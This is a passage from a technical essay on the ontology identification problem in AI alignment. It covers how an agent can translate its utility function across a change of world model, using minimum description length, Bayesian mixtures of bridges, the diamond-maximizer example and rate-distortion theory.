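He also doubts that the agent needs to construct φ at all, because he expects that evidence strong enough to change a scientist's ontology would usually suggest the map as well. His example is special relativity, which limited relative velocities to the range from −c to c, where c is the speed of light, and came with a new rule for combining them. But there are still two natural maps for motion along a line. The first sends each new velocity v to the same old velocity. The second sends it to c·artanh(v/c), a quantity called rapidity, which turns the new rule for combining velocities into the simple addition of the old physics. The two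 maps agree closely at everyday speeds, but for a robot whose utility is its velocity, speeding up from 0.9c to 0.99c is worth 0.09c under the first and 1.17c under the second.

### Short bridges and short utilities

A short bridge and a short old utility function guarantee a short translated one:

K(U∘φ) ≤ K(U) + K(φ) + constant.

A program for U∘φ can consist of the programs for U and φ plus a fixed instruction that feeds the output of φ to U, so the description length of U∘φ is at most the sum of theirs plus a constant. No such bound holds in the other direction, because U∘φ is constant whenever U or φ is constant, however long the program for the other.

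With no constraint, the shortest utility function is a constant, such as 0 everywhere, and an agent that adopts it has no preferences. The residual penalized the constant map, but a search over utility functions alone has no residual to penalize the constant function. Colthurst's constraint excludes constants unless U was already constant, but it refers to blocks of new positions, which φ defines. His method therefore needs the bridge φ before it can search for a utility function.

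The two objectives can also rank the same two bridges differently. Suppose the robot's old goal was only to be in the upper half of the line, so its utility V is 1 for old positions 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest. Ignoring the residual, we get:

| Bridge | Characters | Shortest form of the translated utility | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit, `x%10` | 4 | `x%10>4` | 6 |
| First digit, `x//10` | 5 | `x>49` | 4 |

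The shorter bridge has the longer utility function. Which bridge is right depends on which old positions the new ones correspond to, not on either length. The moves are better evidence about that correspondence than a difference of one or two characters.

Under this goal, an ambiguous bridge can also be harmless. Any map that sends new positions 0 to 49 into old positions 0 to 4, and new positions 50 to 99 into old positions 5 to 9, gives the same V∘φ. There are 5¹⁰⁰ such maps. A table for one of them takes about 332 bits, of which about 232 record distinctions that don't affect V. The other 100 bits record whether each new position is in the upper half. A near-tie between two of these maps doesn't matter to the agent, and a distortion measured in utility would be zero between them. With the original goal, U(x) = x, most of them would lead the robot to different places.

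### Values and planning

Simplicity also fails to identify goals in a related problem, where nobody has changed models. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to infer the person's goals. They split the person into a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the resulting behaviour, or policy, π = p(R), but not p or R.

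Three degenerate pairs reproduce any policy:

- a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function negated.

These pairs have short descriptions because a program can build each of them from any pair that fits the behaviour. It applies the planner to the reward function to get π, then wraps π in one of the three forms. Mindermann and Armstrong call a language reasonable if a few operations of this kind add at most c bits, for some small c. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits.

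One of the operations turns any pair (p, R) into (−p, −R), where the planner −p treats every reward function as its negative. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is the same but the goals are reversed. The negated pair is at most c bits longer than the original, so description length can't reliably separate a person's goals from their reverse.

They also conjecture that any pair people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum length. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers have influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a reasonable planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. I find this part of the argument less convincing because it shows that the reasonable pair is long, but not that anything shorter produces the same behaviour. Critics have added that the same argument would count equally against physics,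 since we could explain every event by an empty initial state and a law that lists all the events. Neither objection affects the negated pair, which stays within c bits of the true one even if the true one is the shortest.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. An appendix to the preprint *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) adds the running time, or its logarithm, to the program length. The degenerate pair whose planner ignores its reward still scores well, and so do the other two if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but someone could still use one pair in some states and another in the rest.

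The degenerate pairs put all the information into one part, like the lookup table and the constant map for the circular building. But the agent with a bridge problem knows more than the observer, because it has U, M0 and M1 and lacks only φ. Fixing the form of the residual also stops information from moving freely between the parts.

Reversing the goal is also harder with a bridge. The agent's U is fixed, so only a different φ can reverse the goal, and that φ predicts equally well only if M0 has a symmetry that reverses U. The button box has such a symmetry. The corridor also has a mirror image, but a map that swapped its ends would get the moves wrong, because the agent can tell its "left" action from its "right" action. The parallel becomes close if the agent gives up the bridge and looks for a short utility function, because nothing then ties the new goal to the old one.

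Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Observation can't supply these assumptions. Colthurst's prior has the same role, and he expects the designers to provide it. He imagines a robot that is averse to risk with one resource and then discovers a second. Its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be averse to risk with the second, and he thinks there is no predetermined right answer.

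### When the values are fixed and the map is not

In the half-line example, many maps gave one utility function. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, have a theory of when this happens in general. They want to learn what a person values from the person's ratings of an AI system, even though the person may misunderstand what the system did. Their belief model of a person has four parts:

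- a set of features that the person cares about;
- an ontology, which gives the strength of each feature in each possible history of the environment;
- a belief function, which gives the strengths that the person believes in after each observation;
- a set of admissible weightings of the features.

The value of a history is the weighted sum of its feature strengths. The person rates an observation by the same sum, using the believed strengths instead.

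Two weightings may agree on every rating and still assign different values to some history. Lang and Forré call the set of such disagreements the ambiguity of the model, and call the model complete if there are none. In a complete model, all admissible weightings that reproduce the ratings agree on the value of every history, so an agent can use any of them.

Such a model always exists in a trivial form, with a single feature, "goodness", whose strength in a history is that history's value. But only someone who already knew the person's values could write it down. An agent that chooses its new utility function without a bridge has a similar problem, because it must know what is good in the new model before it can tell whether it chose well.

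In one of their examples, Colthurst's symmetry condition resolves an ambiguity in the feedback. A hand moves on a two-by-two grid of squares and can press a button on one of them. The person watches from below, so an event and its up-down mirror image look the same. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for pressing in one state and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. The two values cancel in every rating, so adding this function to the true reward would not change the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if the agent considers only press rewards that are the same for rotated and reflected scenes. Symmetry helps here because the person doesn't care which way up the scene is, whereas on Colthurst's line it conflicted with the goal because the robot cared which end it reached.

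Lang and Forré compare two belief models by defining a morphism, a linear map from weightings of the first model's features to weightings of the second's. The map must keep admissible weightings admissible and preserve the value of every history and the rating of every observation. They prove that a morphism exists exactly when the second model can express every combination of values and ratings that the first can. If the second model is also complete, an agent can use it to recover the person's values without learning the person's own features.

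The theorem doesn't make the morphism unique, and the proof extends it arbitrarily to inadmissible weightings. Suppose a person values each parcel that a robot delivers at 2. The robot's new model has no parcels, but it includes counts of signatures and receipts, and each delivery produces one of each. The morphism could put a weight of 2 on signatures, 2 on receipts, or 1 on both. If the person's beliefs about signatures and receipts also always match, all three give the right value to every possible history and the right rating to every observation, so choosing the one with the shortest description does no harm.

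This holds only for the histories that are possible in the model. If the robot discovers that it can forge a signature, histories with a signature and no receipt become possible. A forged signature is worth 2 under the first morphism, 0 under the second and 1 under the third. The person's old ratings fit all three equally well, and under a preference for short descriptions, the choice between the first two would depend on whether "signature" or "receipt" has the shorter code.

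## Diamonds after nuclear physics: one bridge or a weighted mixture

The choice between "signature" and "receipt" mattered only once the robot could forge a signature. In the best-known example of a goal whose original ontology is replaced, the awkward case already exists in nature. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, asks how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to state as maximizing the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

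### Carbon, with or without extra neutrons

Suppose the programmers know chemistry but no nuclear physics. In their M0, each atom is a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bound to. U counts the type-6 tokens whose list contains exactly four other type-6 tokens. The agent then discovers that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, and M1 has no type-6 tokens to count.

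The obvious bridge sends every nucleus with six protons to type 6. Most such nuclei also have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight, which makes it heavier without changing the bonds it forms. "Carbon" can therefore mean any nucleus with six protons, or only a nucleus with six protons and six neutrons. The two readings disagree even about a large crystal of ordinary carbon with a single carbon-14 atom inside it. The carbon-14 atom leaves the count unchanged on the broad reading but lowers it by five on the narrow one, because the atom itself no longer counts as carbon and its four neighbours have only three carbon partners each.

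The two-part score favours the broad bridge. M0 records only types and bonds, and carbon-14 bonds as M0 predicts for type 6, so the broad bridge needs no corrections. The narrow bridge takes longer to state because it has an extra condition. It also leaves carbon-14 without a type, so the sender must describe its bonding separately.

Arbital treats the question as one about values, and compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. A chimpanzee has many of the parts of a human mind, but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions decides, perhaps without noticing, how much chimpanzees matter. The same can happen with carbon. The article suggests, among other options, searching the new model for things made of six X, six Y and six Z that bind to four similar things in a tetrahedron. That template fits electrons, protons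 and neutrons, but excludes carbon-14. A designer who wanted diamonds for jewellery might welcome the exclusion, since carbon-14 is radioactive, but neither model includes jewellery, so it can't affect the score.

### An agent that can only believe in atoms

The programmers might try to avoid the problem by never letting the agent adopt M1. Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, which is a variant of AIXI that considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. It can turn simulated light falling on its webcam into predicted webcam data, so it can weigh these universes against its observations. It can count the diamond in each universe directly, and it takes the action that leads to the most expected diamond.

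In our universe, AIXI-atomic would see the results of quantum experiments through its webcam. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits them is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the webcam. AIXI-atomic would then try to make diamond in the hypothesized universe that contains the computer. It is unclear what it would do in our universe as a result.

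More evidence would not fix this. Classical atoms can form a universal computer, so any quantum model has an atomic counterpart that is longer only by the description of that computer. By the invariance theorem, restricting the agent to atomic models therefore adds only a fixed number of bits to its total prediction loss, however much it observes.

The giant computer also defines a bridge, which sends each quantum state to an arrangement of atoms in which the computer's memory records that state. M0 then predicts everything correctly, because the simulated physics runs on the atomic physics. But the bridge has to describe the contents of the memory, including the whole program for quantum physics, so it contains M1, just as the lookup table did for the circular building. The two-part score never selects this bridge, because the constant map needs no computer and only a few bits more than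 M1 itself.

As Arbital points out, AIXI-atomic behaves exactly like an agent that believes in universes made of quarks but gives them all the same utility. If no action makes a difference under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has no effect on the agent's decisions, however probable it is. The agent therefore puts all its effort into the few improbable universes where its utility still varies. An average over bridges also has this property, which can help or hurt.

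### Two policies

Suppose an agent has adopted M1 and has several bridges with similar total lengths. The MDL policy picks the bridge φ with the shortest total length and acts on U∘φ alone. The mixture policy weights each bridge in proportion to 2^(−total length), with the weights summing to 1, and values a new state s at the weighted average of U(φ(s)) over all the bridges.

The policies hardly differ for the carbon readings. If the narrow bridge is 10 bits longer, its weight is 1/1,025, and the mixture values an atom in a pure carbon-14 diamond at 0.999. The corridor is the harder case, because the lengths of its four best maps are within half a bit of each other. Under the efficient code, each map that merges rooms at an end has 1.35 times the weight of a map that merges rooms in the middle. The table also gives the weights under the code that writes each correction in two bits.

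| Map | Utility of new room 4 | Weight, efficient code | Weight, two-bit corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,3,4) | 0 | 0.287 | 0.237 |
| (1,2,2,3,4) | 0 | 0.213 | 0.263 |
| (1,2,3,3,4) | 0 | 0.213 | 0.263 |
| (1,2,3,4,4) | 1 | 0.287 | 0.237 |
| Mixture | | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Each of the two maps with the shortest descriptions, used alone, makes room 4 worth either 0 or 1. The mixture makes it worth 0.29. Room 5 is worth 1 under all four maps, and the other 1,020 maps together have only a few percent of the weight. An agent using the mixture would give up as much as 0.71 of its goal's value to take the last step from room 4 to room 5. Averaging the maps is equivalent to using one stochastic bridge that sends room 4 to old room 4 with probability 0.29 and to old room 3 otherwise, so a mixture is one more candidate for φ in de Blanc's framework.

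De Blanc expected an agent to hold a probability distribution over many ontologies, with a utility function translated into each one before anyone switches the agent on. This is a mixture over models whose weights would shift with observations, and mathematicians have compared the two policies most thoroughly in that situation.

### What is proved about prediction

The MDL and Bayesian predictors both use a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to the next symbol of a sequence. One hypothesis is assumed to be true. The MDL predictor uses the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part code for the data so far. The Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, with weights that start at 2^(−length of the hypothesis's code) and change with the evidence.

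The difference between MDL and a weighted mixture is easiest to see when every hypothesis predicts a definite sequence. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, sorts the hypotheses by length, with the true one at position m. MDL uses the shortest hypothesis that has not yet failed, and each mistake eliminates at least that one, so it makes at most m − 1 mistakes. A weighted majority vote makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the true hypothesis's initial weight, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight while the true hypothesis keeps its own. With weights proportional to 1/i² for hypothesis number i, a true hypothesis at position 1,000 allows up to 999 mistakes for MDL and about 20 for the vote.

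*Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) proves a general version for hypotheses that give probabilities. It bounds the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over all time. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the bound is ln(1/w) for the mixture and 21/w for the usual form of MDL, which picks one hypothesis and predicts with it. If the true hypothesis takes 20 bits, so that w is 2^-20, the first bound is about 14 and the second about 22 million. Both are finite, so both predictors converge to the true probabilities.

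The larger bound isn't just a weakness of the proof. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, the truth is a fair coin, the rivals are N coins with biases that shrink towards zero, and all have equal weight. MDL's total error is then at least (N − 4)/84, so it grows in proportion to 1/w. They consider this case tolerable in practice, because the error at any one time is small and falls steadily. With other classes of hypotheses, the error stays large for a long time.

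MDL looks much better when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, bound its rate of convergence by an "index of resolvability". For n observations, this is the smallest value of L(q)/n + D(p‖q) over the candidate distributions q, where p is the true one. The length penalty L(q)/n shrinks as n grows, so MDL can select longer hypotheses. When the list contains p, MDL eventually selects it and stays with it.

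Hutter extends convergence to predictions about the whole infinite future, for any countable list of hypotheses that contains the true one. However, MDL may never settle on the true hypothesis. Poland and Hutter give an example with two hypotheses. The true one has weight 1/8 and predicts 0 forever. The other has weight 7/8 and assigns probability 2^(−t) to a 1 at time t. As the zeros continue, the second hypothesis's score falls toward about 29% of its initial value, or 0.25, while the true hypothesis's score stays at 0.125. The second hypothesis therefore always stays at least one bit ahead. This doesn't harm prediction, because the two hypotheses soon make almost identical forecasts.

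### When every bridge predicts equally well

We can apply these theorems to bridges by treating M1 paired with each candidate φ as a separate hypothesis. All these hypotheses make the same predictions as M1, so the loss bounds hold but give the agent no information about its goal.

The proofs rely on observations to separate the true hypothesis from its rivals. Hutter notes that for independent draws, the evidence for the true distribution p over a rival q grows on average by D(p‖q) per observation. Between two bridges this divergence is zero, so observations don't favor either one. The theorems also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list, but there may be no true bridge, as when the programmers never thought about carbon-14.

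Errors about goals also persist. Suppose the agent wakes in room 4 each day and decides whether to walk to room 5, and the programmers care only about room 5. An agent committed to (1,2,3,4,4) sees no reason to move. It misses the goal every day, even though it always predicts its observations perfectly.

The mixture's exponentially smaller bound is therefore not a reason to mix bridges. A weaker reason is that if the weights are the probabilities that each bridge is the right one, choosing actions by the mixture maximizes expected value by definition. Even if the weights are not those probabilities, the possible loss is bounded. When U runs from 0 to 1 and the right bridge has weight w, the action the mixture chooses is at most (1 − w)/w worse than the best action, measured by the right bridge. This bound is 0.11 for w = 0.9. For the corridor it is about 2.5, which guarantees nothing, since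 no action can be more than 1 worse than another.

The case for a weighted mixture depends on whether the weights count as probabilities. Grünwald's defence of MDL doesn't require shorter hypotheses to be more likely to be true, because data will correct a bad starting point. Someone who mixes bridges does need that assumption, or another justification for the weights, because the initial weights never change.

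### What can go wrong with a mixture

Averaging utilities makes sense only if they share a scale. Utilities computed through different bridges do, because each bridge passes its result to the same U. Utility functions found directly, by Colthurst's method, have no common scale. On his line of 100 positions, x and x/10 express the same preferences, but they give different results when averaged with a rival reading of the goal, such as the last digit of x. With x/10, position 9 scores 4.95 and position 20 scores 1. With x, position 9 scores 9 and position 20 scores 10. The mixed agent therefore prefers position 9 in the first case and position 20 in the second, although the factor of ten had no meaning before the mixing.

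Large values are a more serious problem. The number of diamond atoms has no upper limit in M0, so a bridge may map a new state with n diamond atoms to an old state with 10^10000 times as many. Such a bridge predicts badly, which lowers its weight. But in a code that allows corrections, like the one for the corridor, this loss is bounded because the sender can always correct everything. If the bound is 10,000 bits, the corrections divide the weight by at most about 10^3010. The multiplier takes nine characters to write in Python, or 72 bits, and raises the value by far more than the weight falls. With larger multipliers, the gain exceeds the loss by even more, so the average over all bridges is not finite. Like AIXI-atomic, the mixed agent would act on whichever absurd hypothesis gave the most diamonds.

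The usual fix is to bound U. Bridges whose weights sum to ε can then shift the average by no more than ε times the range of U, so an agent can safely ignore bridges whose total weight is small enough. But a diamond maximizer's goal is unbounded by design, so bounding U changes the goal.

An agent that uses a mixture can also choose an action that isn't best under any single bridge. Suppose a line has ten positions, 0 to 9, the agent wants the high end, and its new model doesn't distinguish one end from the other. Two mirror-image bridges tie, so they get equal weight. If U(x) is the square root of x, each end averages 1.5 and the two middle positions average about 2.1, so the agent walks to the middle. If U(x) = x, every position averages 4.5 and the agent is indifferent. If U(x) = x², it walks to either end. All three functions rank the positions in the same order, and programmers who had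 only the order in mind could have written any of them. Going to the middle is reasonable insurance if they meant the square root literally, but it is an accident of their choice of function if they picked it for convenience.

### What can go wrong with a single bridge

The committed agent avoids all this but treats a difference of 0.43 bits as decisive. By the weights above, the two end-merging maps hold 57% of the total and the two middle-merging maps 43%, which is a poor reason to ignore either pair. The two end-merging maps tie exactly, so the tie-breaking rule also decides the value of room 4. Poland and Hutter can leave tie-breaking arbitrary in their main theorems because ties between hypotheses do a predictor no lasting harm.

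Formatting also matters more when the agent uses a single map. With two-bit corrections, the winning maps change and room 4 drops to 0 for certain, while the mixture only moves from 0.29 to 0.24. The same contrast appears if M1 keeps growing and the agent keeps recomputing the scores. Poland and Hutter construct a pair of hypotheses for which, with probability at least 3/4, MDL switches between them forever. A predictor can tolerate this, but an agent that changed goals with each switch would keep undoing its own work.

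The constant map is another reason to hesitate before committing to one bridge. It can win when M1 is only a few short laws, and an agent committed to it has no preferences. In a mixture, the constant map adds the same amount to every state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The next-best bridges then determine those choices, even if their combined weight is small. The same property led AIXI-atomic astray. Here it helps by giving the agent preferences, but the bridges that take over might be good or absurd.

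### Asking the programmers

An agent certain of its bridge also sees no value in asking whether room 4 counts, but a mixed agent does. Suppose the last step of the corridor reduces the reward by 0.8. Without asking, the mixed agent stays in room 4, where it expects 0.29, because walking on to room 5 would leave it with only 0.2. If it could ask first, it would learn with probability 0.29 that room 4 counts, and would stay and collect 1. Otherwise it would walk on and collect 0.2. Its average would then be 0.43, so the answer is worth 0.14 to it.

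Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of optimising a probabilistic mix, especially when the candidates call for different strategies. The example above suggests that asking and weighting go together, because the agent can use the weights to decide which questions are worth the programmers' time. A question about carbon-14 at odds of a thousand to one probably isn't, unless the agent is about to produce a lot of carbon-14.

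The article also points out that its own advice relies on the word "programmer", which belongs to the old ontology too. If M0 says that programmers consist of carbon atoms, an agent that finds only quantum fields may not know whom to ask. Defining programmers by what appears on a particular webcam leads back to goals about sense data and fails when the webcam changes.

A commenter on the article doubts that this is a real difficulty. The commenter argues that an agent that learned from perception what a programmer is can use the same method again under its new physics, and that its beliefs about programmers will probably adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter blames the diamond example, which tempts people to write the goal by hand in a fixed ontology, and says the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response.

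The reply is fair about finding the programmers. A belief about who types the answers makes predictions that observations can correct, unlike a belief about what "carbon" was supposed to mean. The candidate bridges also need to agree only on who the programmers are, which they can do while disagreeing about neutrons. The reply helps less with the content of the answer, because the programmers have to understand the new model themselves to say whether carbon-14 counts, and they may find that they never had a view.

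## From atoms to temperature: bridges that discard detail

The broad reading of "carbon" ignores neutrons, and any bridge from a finer model to a coarser one must discard some detail. De Blanc introduced the problem with the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, an extreme case that he never worked out. A bridge for that goal must discard nearly all the detail in the new physics. The agent has to decide how many bits to keep and which ones.

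As a toy example, suppose M1 divides the region into 100 cells, each either on (energetic) or off. Each cell is on with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so a complete description of the region takes 100 bits. The temperature depends only on how many cells are on.

The length of a bridge doesn't determine how much detail it keeps. In Python, `x` keeps the whole pattern and `0` keeps nothing, and each takes one character. `sum(x)`, which counts the cells that are on, takes six. L(φ) measures the bits needed to write the rule down once. The number of bits the rule keeps about each state is a separate quantity, which information theorists call the rate.

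### The lowest rate for a given error

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory finds the lowest rate that keeps errors within a chosen limit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, review the classical version, which goes as follows:

- Choose a distortion measure, a number that expresses how bad it is to represent x by z. For a single cell, let it be 0 if x and z agree and 1 if they differ.
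- Consider every rule, random ones included, that turns x into z. Given the probabilities of x, each rule has an average distortion. It also has a mutual information I(X;Z), the average number of bits that z carries about x.
- Among the rules with an average distortion of at most δ, find the smallest mutual information. This is the rate-distortion function R(δ).

Shannon proved that encoding n independent draws with average distortion at most δ takes at least nR(δ) bits, and that codes can come as close as we like to this bound if n is large enough.

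For a fair cell, x carries 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 minus the bits still missing once we know z. All that is missing is whether the cell differs from z. If that happens with probability δ, where δ is at most 1/2, it takes on average

H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ))

bits to say so. No rule can therefore do better than 1 − H(δ), and a rule that makes z a fair coin that differs from x with probability δ achieves it. For δ = 0.11, the two terms of H are 0.35 and 0.15, so R is 0.5. With an 11% error allowance, 100 cells need about 50 bits.

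The saving comes from letting one pattern represent many. Of the 2^100 possible patterns, about 2^47 differ from a given pattern in 11 cells or fewer. A list that has a representative within 11 cells of every pattern therefore needs at least 2^53 entries, so naming one takes at least 53 bits. The half bit per cell is the limit for long strings, and 100 cells are not quite enough to reach it. Still, this is much better than storing the first 50 cells and guessing the rest, which takes 50 bits but gets 25 cells wrong on average.

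The rate rises smoothly as we allow fewer wrong cells. It is 19 bits for 25 wrong cells in 100, 50 bits for 11, 71 for five and 92 for one. No point on this curve stands out as the right amount of detail.

### Which errors matter

The 50-bit description is a poor guide to temperature. For the agent, reading an ideal 50-bit description only reduces the standard deviation of the number of cells that are on from 5 to 3.1, because the errors are spread evenly across the cells and don't fully cancel. The count takes only 4.4 bits and gives the temperature exactly, but it is nearly useless for predicting individual cells. The best guess from the count is "all on" or "all off", which gets about 46 cells wrong.

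An agent that aims to keep the temperature within a band needs even less information. Suppose U is 1 when 45 to 55 cells are on and 0 otherwise. Then U is 1 with probability 0.73, so it carries 0.84 bits.

| What the agent must get right | What the shortest code keeps | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell | the whole pattern | 100 |
| 89% of the cells | a blurred pattern | 50 |
| The number of cells that are on | the count | 4.4 |
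| Whether 45 to 55 cells are on | yes or no | 0.84 |

The distortion measure therefore determines the bridge. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that choosing a distortion measure usually means choosing which aspects of the data are relevant. Someone compressing sound can penalise the loss of inaudible frequencies lightly, because people know which frequencies they can hear. An agent that has just changed its model of physics has no comparable knowledge of which details matter to its goal.

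### A level of detail for a single pattern

Shannon's function is an average, so it requires the probabilities of all possible patterns. de Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, call this source distribution "elusive" and work with individual objects instead. The individual version goes back to a 1974 proposal by Kolmogorov, and it offers some hope of finding the right level of detail without anyone choosing it.

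Kolmogorov described an object x coarsely by naming a finite set S that contains it. A simple set is usually large and leaves much about x open, and a smaller set usually takes longer to describe. His structure function gives the best trade-off:

h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

A two-part code for x can name S and then give the position of x in S, so K(S) + log₂|S| can't fall below K(x) by more than a constant. Up to that constant, the graph of h stays on or above the line K(x) − α. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, call the simplest set that reaches this line the minimal sufficient statistic. Simpler sets leave out some regularity in x, and more complex ones use their extra bits to describe noise.

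In this example, a cold region has 20 of its 100 cells on, in no particular arrangement. The table replaces K with a simple code that uses log₂ 101 = 6.7 bits to state a count. In the third row, two of the first ten cells are on.

| Set that contains the pattern | Bits to name the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns of 100 cells | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Patterns with exactly 20 cells on | 6.7 | 68.9 | 75.5 |
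| The same, with the first ten cells also given | 13.8 | 61.7 | 75.5 |
| This pattern alone | 75.5 | 0 | 75.5 |

The first 6.7 bits give the count, which is the temperature, and they shorten the rest of the message by 31 bits. After that, each additional bit about the set saves only one bit in giving the position within it, so the curve bends at the count. An agent could use this to decide how much detail to keep, adding more only while each extra bit saves more than one.

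*Rate Distortion and Denoising* applies the same idea to strings with any reasonable distortion measure. Its function r(δ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within distortion δ of x. The paper describes a test in which the experimenters added random noise to a black-and-white picture of a cross and used a real compressor in place of K. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The curve levelled off sharply near 250 bits, and the best picture at that point differed from the clean cross in only three pixels.

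The bend worked for the experimenters because they wanted the cross. Temperature is more like the noise. An agent whose goal concerned the amount of noise would need the number of pixels the procedure discarded, rather than the picture it kept.

### When the curve has no bend

If 50 of the 100 cells are on, the bend disappears. Stating the count takes 6.7 bits and the position another 96.3, for a total 3 bits longer than the pattern itself. With a code designed for fair cells, stating a count of 50 takes only 3.65 bits, which brings the total to exactly 100. The curve runs down the line from the start, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of all patterns, which gives the agent no information about the temperature. The agent's goal still depends on the count as much as it did in the cold region.

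Where the curve runs along the line, many different descriptions are equally good. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, consider a random string of n bits. One set contains all strings that share its left half, and another contains all strings that share its right half. Each set takes n/2 bits to describe and leaves n/2 bits unspecified, but the two descriptions have no information in common. If the agent's goal concerned the temperature of the left half of the region, the first description would keep everything the agent needs and the second would keep none of it.

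Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that other strings have curves that are nearly flat over a wide range, so they need almost the same rate whether we allow one bit in six to be wrong or one in three. For such a string of a million bits, about 82,000 bits are enough to get five-sixths of it right, while a typical random string would need 350,000. The theorem's error term is proportional to √(n log n), which is about 4,500 for a million bits. For the toy region's 100 cells it is about 26, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything there.

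For some strings, no simple set is good enough, so the curve reaches the line only at a high complexity. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that random processes almost never produce such strings. The probability that a randomised program outputs a string with no good description of α bits or fewer is at most about 2^(−α), apart from a factor that depends on the string's length. An agent can probably ignore this case, but it still can't compute where the bend is. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that these curves can't be calculated from x and K(x) alone, but can be if the position of the bend is also known.

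### A bend can pick out the wrong information

At a sharp bend in the curve, all the best sets contain nearly the same information, but Vereshchagin and Shen explain why this is less helpful than it looks. Imagine a machine that lists all strings of complexity at most m in the order it finds them. We cut the list into blocks whose sizes are different powers of two, largest first, and describe x by the block that contains it. Wherever the curve drops steeply just before the bend, such a block is as good as any other set, so the best sets there contain nearly the same information as the block.

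But the block's information has little to do with x. If the block takes i bits to describe, it contains essentially the same information as the number of strings of complexity at most i. Vereshchagin and Shen imagine someone trying to restore two old recordings, each a mixture of music and noise, by finding the minimal sufficient statistic of each. The procedure might return the same information for both.

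One remedy is to accept a set only if a short program computes it from x and also halts on every other input. Vereshchagin and Shen call such sets strong models. The requirement suits bridges because φ must give an answer for every new state. A bridge that sends each new state to one old state divides the new states into classes, one for each old state. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that strong models are essentially the classes of divisions with short descriptions. Restricting the search to strong models therefore leaves only the sets that some short bridge produces, such as "all patterns with 20 cells on".

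This restriction sometimes excludes the best description. Vereshchagin and Shen construct strings of length n and complexity 2n/3 with an optimal set that takes n/3 bits to describe. Every set that can be computed from the string by a program of up to n/3 bits that always halts is worse by about n/3 bits in complexity or size. The restriction also doesn't break the tie between the left and right halves, since a very short program that always halts can copy out either half.

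### Measuring distortion by forecasts

If the shape of the curve doesn't select the detail that matters, the agent needs a distortion measure from somewhere else. One candidate is the quality of its forecasts. In the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, the distortion between a state and its code is the KL divergence between two probability distributions. In the version that matters here, they are the forecast from the full state and the forecast from the code alone. The method then minimises

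I(X;Z) + β · (average divergence),

where β sets how many bits of description one bit of lost forecast is worth. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007), which estimates how much information a process stores, uses an algorithm of this kind.

Suppose every cell in the region switches with probability 1/10 each second, and the agent has a thermometer that shows the count. The current count then predicts future readings as well as the full pattern does, so the bottleneck can discard everything except the count without loss. It picks the right 4.4 bits without any information about the goal.

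It does so only because of the thermometer. If the agent also has a camera that shows individual cells, the pattern predicts the images better than the count does, and a large β will make the code keep much more than the count. If every cell instead takes a new random value each second, the present doesn't help predict the future, so the bottleneck keeps nothing, even though the goal still depends on the count at each moment. In the button box, where "on" and "off" sound alike, the bottleneck would merge them and lose the distinction that the goal depends on.

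In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) restates the general result for learned world models. A state can be sufficient for predicting observations and still omit differences that affect reward. A full probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done, is enough for any reward defined on those states, but it keeps the fine detail that the bridge was supposed to reduce. Kim adds that a model trained only on observed transitions may not predict the effects of other actions. If an agent has watched a region only while its heater was off, it might not need to distinguish a working heater from a broken one to make its forecasts.

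The residual in the two-part score is also a distortion of this kind, because it grows when M0's predictions through φ are poor. The score fixes the exchange rate, with one bit of bridge worth one bit of residual, whereas β is free. Mollica (2024), in *A note on complexity in efficient communication analyses of semantic typology*, asks when the two approaches agree, for the question of how languages divide up domains such as colour. In Mollica's terms, the bottleneck and description length match on average and for long data under four conditions:

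- each meaning has exactly one word;
- the speaker has one particular object in mind;
- the description language can express every possible set of objects;
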